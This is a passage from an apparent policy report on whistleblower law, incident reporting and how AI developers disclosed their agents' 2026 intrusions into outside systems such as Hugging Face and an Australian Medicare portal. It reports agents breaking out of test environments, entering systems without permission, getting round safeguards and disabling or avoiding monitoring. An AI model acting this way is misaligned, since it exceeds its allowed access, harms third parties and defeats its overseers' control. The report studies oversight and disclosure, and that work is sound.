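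Opinions from staff can still have an effect. Coxon's posts gave politicians a reason to ask questions, and Kokotajlo's refusal ended a contract that had bound hundreds of people. But a company can answer an opinion with its own, as OpenAI did when it praised its safety record. Microsoft, by contrast, had to change its account of India because someone had described a specific test there, and whether that test had taken place was a matter of fact.

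## Whistleblower laws, incident reporting and company channels

Whistleblower laws are meant to make it safer for staff to disclose evidence as well as opinions, by forbidding employers to punish them for taking that evidence to the authorities. But most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and building a dangerous AI model is usually legal.

### Dangers that break no law

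California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects an employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about something she reasonably believes is illegal. It generally doesn't protect an engineer who reports that a model can help design a pathogen, because a model's having that ability usually isn't illegal.

Federal law has the same gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that no single federal law protects whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. The laws for private companies each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues cite the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether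 any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, also protects employees of listed companies. A listed company may not punish an employee who tells a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor about what she reasonably believes is a fraud on shareholders. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, its staff can use this law if they believe the company has hidden a serious fault from investors, but they would have to present a danger to the public as a danger to the share price.

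### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI met both. Developers have trained larger models since, so the law probably covers more companies now.

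SB 53 protects some reports about dangers that break no law, but only when a "covered employee" makes the report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

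A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large it is.

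The threshold applies to the damage a disaster would cause, not to the expected loss. Suppose an engineer sees a one in twenty chance that an AI agent will cause $3 billion of damage. The expected loss is $150 million, but the risk could still qualify because the damage would exceed $1 billion. If she were certain that the agent would cause $900 million of damage, the risk would not qualify.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. Courts may have to settle this, and in the meantime an engineer who wants to speak up has to guess which reading a judge would choose.

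Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 itself under section 1102.5, and SB 53 created several new duties. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under that plan. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so any employee may now tell the attorney general about a system card that denies a danger the company knows of. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably protects a lot of soft wording.

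Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody is hurt or killed. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt, so Anthropic would not have had to report its blackmail scenario.

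Under SB 53, the public cannot use California's public records law to obtain these incident reports, the quarterly summaries of internal risks or the reports from covered employees. But from January 2027 the state must publish yearly anonymised accounts of the incident and employee reports it has reviewed.

### What the late amendments removed

Legislators narrowed the bill in the last weeks before it passed. San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, found that between 2 and 5 September 2025 legislators replaced dozens of lines with wording that restricted whistleblower protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the main changes made since the committee first approved the bill.

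| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The last change matters most for suppression, because outsiders have no other regular source of information about models that only staff can use. The loss of protection for contractors is also serious, since developers often hire them to attack models to find faults.

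Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newsroom he could not recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people could claim protection, some would use it unfairly, and that developers had a real interest in their trade secrets. His concern is fair for disclosures to the press but much weaker for reports to the attorney general, which the law keeps out of public records.

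Under SB 53, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof or prior harm. Some critics therefore overstate the flaw. San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law mostly protects staff only after harm has occurred, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a fault would cause. Still, LawAI expects the high threshold to discourage people from reporting, because few engineers can say whether a new kind of fault would kill 40 people or 60.

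According to LawAI, the state can fine a company only $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower. That is too little to deter a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her lawyers' fees.

### The European Union

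From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation over a report, which would be useful in an industry where couples often work for rival developers. People may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities.

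The directive protects reports of breaches, a limit that resembles California's, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. A developer that ignores a severe danger may therefore be breaking the law, and an engineer who reports it does not have to estimate the number of deaths. Some member states protect more kinds of reports. French law, for example, covers reports of threats to the public interest that break no rule.

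In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers. Staff can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report, but she would take a considerable risk, because European law would be hard to enforce against her employer in California and section 1102.5 covers only breaches of local, state and federal rules.

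The makers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for a first report, while Meta refused to sign. Signatories have two days if a model is involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure such as a power grid, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. These rules go further than California's because the theft of model weights can require a report even if nobody is hurt.

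### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. San Francisco Public Press reports that the act's sponsors left whistleblower protection to the state's existing law. That law covers anything an employee reasonably believes is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", which LawAI points out can include significant harm to a single person. It also covers contractors, so it protects more people than SB 53, even though it wasn't written with AI in mind.

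Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026. That June, a federal proposal prompted Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state and federal rules. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025.

Utah nearly joined them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

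### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a breach of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal an AI company's technology, or a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied the same phrase to government employees without requiring a catastrophe. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' disputes into private arbitration.

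In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the Act itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Act was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

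A second bill could remove some of the state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, submit to outside review and report serious incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

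Section 9(b) would affect whistleblowers indirectly. The law protects most staff in California who report a safety problem only if the company has broken a rule, and the section would cancel many of those rules. Staff would still be protected if they reported breaches of the federal duties that replaced the rules, because section 1102.5 covers federal law. How much protection they lost would therefore depend on how strict those duties were.

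The section may not survive. A revised version that Trahan presented on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, though Obernolte has not formally joined it. By 4 December there were two other serious bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and none of the three would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the revised version's chances, but any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

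### Channels inside the companies

Employees usually complain to their own company first. Three quarters of the people who have won SEC whistleblower awards had tried to raise the matter internally. A good internal channel can therefore get a fault fixed quickly, but people outside the company won't learn of the fault that way.

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. This makes it harder for a board to remain unaware of dangers, as General Motors' directors could when warnings stopped several levels below them.

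The law does not require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign urging AI developers to publish theirs, and found that five of the six it examined had not. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the row over its exit agreements. None of the leading developers reported how many complaints it received or what came of them. One insider told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using them would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI hears mainly from people who are already worried, so these remarks may not be typical.

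The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reported that a company it did not name had answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

OpenAI's policy, first published in October 2024, gives staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may go to government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. At both companies, giving up such clauses does not release anyone from confidentiality.

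LawAI identifies two weaknesses in internal channels. First, a company can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it to try. Second, a company might put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, and they owe their duty to the company, not to the employee. The company could then claim privilege over at least some of what an employee told them.

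### An engineer with an unpublished result

Suppose an engineer at a large developer spends a weekend testing a model that staff already use. She finds that it can break into a water company's control systems without human help, and she believes such an attack could poison hundreds of people. Her manager doubts the result and leaves it out of the risk assessment. The table shows whether whistleblower law would protect her from dismissal if she told somebody outside the company.

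| Law that applies | Regulator | Outside researcher | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if her job covers such risks; otherwise only if she reasonably believes the company broke the law | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes, on a similar test | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to believe the company breached the AI Act | No | Sometimes |
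| US federal law today | Probably not, unless a listed company is defrauding investors | No | No |
| US federal law if Grassley's bill passes | Yes | No | No |

In California, whether she can go to the attorney general depends largely on her job. If she works on catastrophic risk, she probably can. If she normally improves the model's coding, she needs to show that she had reason to think the company broke a rule. That is easy if the developer has published a statement that the model cannot attack infrastructure. It is harder if the developer has said nothing, because its public report only has to cover assessments made under its own plan, and a weekend test may not count.

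She has a better argument about the confidential quarterly summaries, which must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company could reply that she measured what the model can do, not how risky internal use is. A company can't break the rule on summaries by omitting a test that was never run, so the rule gives it one more reason to discourage such experiments.

In New York she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless the danger was imminent. Telling her manager would probably be enough. In the EU she could go to a journalist if she had reported the matter to the authorities and they had taken no suitable action, normally within three months. She could go to a journalist immediately if she had reasonable grounds to think there was an imminent danger to the public. The danger from a model that only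 staff can use might not count as imminent until the company was about to release it.

No law in the table clearly protects her if she privately asks an outside researcher to check the result. This is a serious omission for a technical finding, because the attorney general can read her report but may not have anyone who can judge it. LawAI recommends that the state build up this expertise. OpenAI's October dismissals also give her good reason to avoid private conversations with outside researchers. Her best option might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, because its staff could repeat the test. It is probably a "federal authority" under SB 53, although the law does not define the term.

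### Whether such laws bring out more findings

Experience in other industries suggests that protecting employees from dismissal has some effect on whether they report problems, but that money has more. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety after American states raised unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly. But legal protection often fails people who need it. Richard Moberly found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage in the first three years of cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. Many may have had weak cases, but the low rate would have given little encouragement to an employee considering a report.

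Rewards have a clearer record. Employees exposed a far larger share of frauds in health care, where they can earn money by reporting them, than in other industries. In 2015, a year after the General Motors recall, Congress created similar rewards for reports of car defects. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, told NHTSA in 2016 that his company was mishandling defects in its engines, and Hyundai fired him. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia later agreed to penalties of $210 million, and in 2021 NHTSA paid him more than $24 million. His evidence resembled what an AI engineer might have, because it concerned a safety fault rather than false accounts.

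Grassley's bill offers no reward, as The Legal 500 points out, and neither does SB 53. A safety researcher at a leading developer may hold equity worth millions, so the right to sue for her job back gives her only a modest incentive to report. Kim's reward depended on the regulator's power to fine Hyundai. An American regulator would find it hard to reward an engineer for revealing a danger that broke no law, because there would be no fine to share.

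Aviation handles incident reports differently. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the scheme the next year. It removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, and anyone can search a public database of them. California's incident reports come from the company and stay confidential, so engineers at rival developers cannot use them to look for the same faults in their own models.

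## How AI developers disclosed their agents' intrusions in 2026

Because California keeps its incident reports confidential, the public has learned about AI accidents from developers, victims, journalists and independent researchers. In several accidents in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computers without permission during training or testing. These intrusions are a better test of whether developers disclose problems than research papers are, because a break-in happens on a particular day and has a victim who needs to hear about it. With a paper, staff can argue for months about whether the experiment is good enough to publish.

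The table below treats a developer as knowing about an intrusion once its staff had traced it to their own agents.

| Victim (developer) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 20 July | Noticed by 16 July; heard from OpenAI by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
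| Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Before September | – | 4 September | Independent researchers |
| Outside systems (Google) | – | – | – | By 29 September | – |

Google's row is nearly empty because the best account of its case is one sentence in the New York Times report that DT Next published. According to that sentence, which gives no dates, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all revealed that their models attacked outside systems during testing without the companies' knowledge.

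Three of the cases have dates precise enough to calculate the lags, in days.

| Victim | Attack to developer's knowing | Knowing to telling the victim | Knowing to public | Attack to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Medicare portal | 55 | 29 | 42 | 97 |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |

The Hugging Face figures are counted from the last day of the attack, and Anthropic's depend on when in April its first case occurred. OpenAI may have learned of the Medicare intrusion a little before 12 August, which would shorten the first lag and lengthen the next two.

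In all three cases, more time passed between the intrusion and the developer noticing it than between the developer noticing it and the public finding out. The usual measure of disclosure lag starts when the company learns of a problem, so it leaves out the longer period. A developer that seldom reads its logs could therefore do well on this measure even if the public learned of intrusions long after they happened.

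### Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had a security alert on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and made a public announcement on 21 July. In its later lawsuit, California instead writes that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

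One day is very quick, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, so its investigators had plenty of evidence that might have led them to OpenAI. The case supports the view that secrets come out, at least when the victim has its own logs, but it is poor evidence of what a developer will do when the victim has noticed nothing.

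In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it did not realise the importance of the earlier behaviour. They made some repairs and testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

This fits what Vaughan calls structural secrecy better than a cover-up, because one group had seen the behaviour and another had the authority to act. Counting from late May, the lag is about eight weeks instead of one day. Outsiders know about the missed signs because OpenAI published them on 26 August, the day METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. A company trying to protect its reputation above all else would have begun its account on 19 July.

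### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion when it happened. OpenAI and the Australian government both say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency checks that inbox once a day and saw the message on 11 September.

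The delay mattered because the portal still had the flaw. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings. Wanting a complete account is reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a one-line warning first and the full report later. The company contacted Hugging Face within about a day, when Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked. It took at least 29 days to contact Australia, where nobody knew about the intrusion. The Hugging Face attack was more urgent, and the Medicare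 intrusion was two months old by August, but OpenAI still moved faster in the case where silence would have protected it less.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Sam Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier that month. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the intrusion, and it is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then.

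On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, and would support laws requiring companies to report breaches.

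The Australian government caused part of the delay in informing the public. Thirteen days passed between OpenAI's email and Albanese's announcement, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until 19 September. A briefing for ministers called it "low impact". The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". That was reasonable while staff were still checking the system, but it shows that a victim may also prefer silence. If a developer tells only the affected party, the public may not hear about an intrusion soon.

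Of the three views, this case best supports the one that expects developers to soften their findings. OpenAI reported an intrusion that nobody else had detected, which a company trying to hide it would not have done, but it waited until the report suited its own investigation. The case also counts against the belief that such secrets cannot last, because Australia had missed the intrusion for 84 days and might never have found it.

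### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence against concealment among the intrusions of 2026. The company had stronger reasons to keep quiet than OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, because two of the three organisations that its models entered had not noticed, and it was still trying to reach the third when it went public (bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*). Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July, wrote to the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

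However, Anthropic had held the records of the earliest case since April. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, which helps explain why staff missed them, though the review took only two days to find them. Anthropic was not suppressing these findings before July, because its staff had not yet discovered the intrusions.

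OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out. Anthropic may have benefited from the timing, since its three cases looked modest beside an attack by hundreds of agents.

The case therefore partly supports the view that secrecy fails, because a rival's disclosure set off the review. It shows little about leaks or staff mobility, since no leaker or departing employee seems to have been involved. It is hard to know when Anthropic would have read those records if OpenAI had said nothing.

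Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The Indian Express reported in September that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also disclosed such incidents, months after they happened.

### The German wiki and the promise to report

OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on the site, which software developers had edited only about 20 times in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It wrote on X that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according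 to Gizmodo.

This is the clearest case of concealment in the table, because people who knew about the incident decided to withhold it. OpenAI's defence, that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, makes it look more like softening. No rule required anyone at OpenAI to report an incident that staff did not class as a breach, just as no deadline applied to a dangerous fault at General Motors because it was labelled "customer convenience". The harm was probably small, but outsiders would have learned from the hijacked wiki that agents were acting outside their limits on the public internet, months before they attacked Hugging Face.

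Outsiders uncovered the secret by examining the edit history, which supports the view that intrusions are hard to hide. According to CNA, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

On 16 September OpenAI promised to report misalignment regularly and published six cases. The earliest dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. OpenAI said this initial set did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents it had in mind, so readers could not tell from it how bad the worst case was.

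Altman committed OpenAI to a "great culture of transparent reporting", Financial Express reported. The explanations for its earlier delays have come mostly from the company and its other executives. By their account, OpenAI had planned to publish cases of misbehaviour in batches, at longer intervals. It had not counted the wiki as a security incident, and it had wanted to finish investigating before it wrote to Australia. These explanations are all plausible, and they also show that before September OpenAI could decide for itself in each case how long to wait.

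On 18 September a member of an Australian minister's staff asked whether OpenAI's new deadlines of six and twelve business days covered the Medicare intrusion. If the twelve-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publicly disclose the intrusion by 28 August, 13 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But an intrusion into a foreign government's website would very likely have counted as a complex case, which has no deadline.

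Later disclosures have been faster. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI announced the failure within about a week. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said that none of these interactions was a breach. These are good signs, but journalists, regulators and several governments were all asking OpenAI that month what else it knew.

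### Warnings before the attacks

The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring did so months before the Hugging Face attack. The New York Times also reported that other staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. These staff said managers brushed the questions aside or acted on them too slowly.

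Outside researchers who reported security problems to OpenAI had a similar experience. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from one of Anthropic's models. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a non-profit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a fault that could expose a user's private chats. OpenAI fixed it only after one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

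Both episodes show how the company received reports of danger, though neither involved an internal finding. If people who report faults get a hostile reply or none, others will probably report fewer, and the company will know less even if nobody orders silence. The newspaper's account warrants caution because employees who feel ignored may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and because the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI said it had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised, but also recognised "a need to move faster".

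If the Times has reported the emails accurately, executives cannot claim that the warning never reached them. Their silence is not suppression in itself, because a company need not publish every staff complaint. But it would matter if, as California alleges, OpenAI was telling the public at the same time that it monitored its tests closely.

### Incidents that outsiders have not seen

On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the two companies' models had acted in ways an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These actions included getting round safeguards, taking over websites and trying to avoid monitoring. According to a summary by A News, the incidents occurred in real use as well as in testing, and many had not become public.

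The number may overstate the problem. Some of the incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, and many were failed attempts. Axios's sources said that most were not known to have caused real harm, although the total could grow. Publishing tens of thousands of logs would not be useful, and reviewers need time to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones. A developer could still publish a monthly count by type and severity, which would reveal little to a rival or an attacker. Neither company is known to have done so by then.

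The first table therefore contains only disclosed intrusions, and omits any that developers concealed or have not found. The lags are also short partly because the cases are recent. The earliest attack with a known month happened in April 2026, so no lag in the table could be longer than a few months. Any lag visible by the end of 2026 would be short even if AI developers were as secretive as the asbestos companies.

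### California's complaint

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The difference gives a rough estimate of how many cases are missing from the public record.

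If both figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents OpenAI had counted were not public. This is close to the earlier estimate, based mainly on drug trials, that an unfavourable finding has about a 60% chance of reaching outsiders late, softened or not at all. The match may be partly luck. OpenAI supplied the larger number, and nobody has confirmed that each case was serious. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* warns that the count does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may also publish more of the incidents once it has investigated them. But more than half had no public report, so OpenAI's typical disclosure lag must be longer than the single day of the Hugging Face case.

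The state's main charge is that OpenAI misled people by repeatedly assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If a court agrees, OpenAI would have described its safeguards as better than it knew them to be, a form of concealment that the disclosure lags do not measure. It will be hard for the state to show what executives knew when they gave each assurance, but the emails that the Times described could help.

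California also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office said the company had not answered its detailed questions (the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)).

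This charge is in some tension with the state's strongest figure, which came from OpenAI itself. The company told the attorney general about more than 80 incidents, including many that neither the public nor independent researchers knew about. According to the state, it withheld the details investigators needed to work out what had gone wrong. If that account is accurate, OpenAI's response was a form of soft suppression. However, companies often resist broad subpoenas at first and negotiate over what they must hand over, so an incomplete first response is common even when there is little to hide.

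OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand its models' misbehaviour, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its new reporting framework (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Pusateri is right that other major developers have found the problem, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

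The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. SB 53 probably gave it little help with the intrusions themselves, since nobody is known to have been hurt. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each company, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders would matter far more than the penalties.

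The lawsuit could lead AI developers to disclose more or less. California took much of its evidence from OpenAI's own reports, including an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, so some lawyers will advise developers to publish less. But if the court penalises OpenAI for the incidents it left out, those lawyers will have a reason to recommend publishing more.

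## What outside evaluators may see and publish

California got its figure of more than 80 incidents from OpenAI, so the state had to trust the company's list. An evaluator working inside an AI company could read the logs directly and might find an incident that staff had not thought worth listing.

### How access changes the odds

An evaluator who can see the test records knows whether a silent firm has a result to hide, which the investors in Dye's model could not know. Without revealing anything confidential, she can report that a test exists and that the system card leaves it out. Staff will take that into account when they decide what to put in the card.

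The size of the effect depends on who chooses what the evaluator examines. Suppose a developer has 50 internal findings about a model and has left three bad ones out of the system card. If the evaluator picks ten of the 50 at random, she has about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the missing three. If the company picks the ten, her chance may be zero. If an engineer tells her where to look, she will almost certainly find them.

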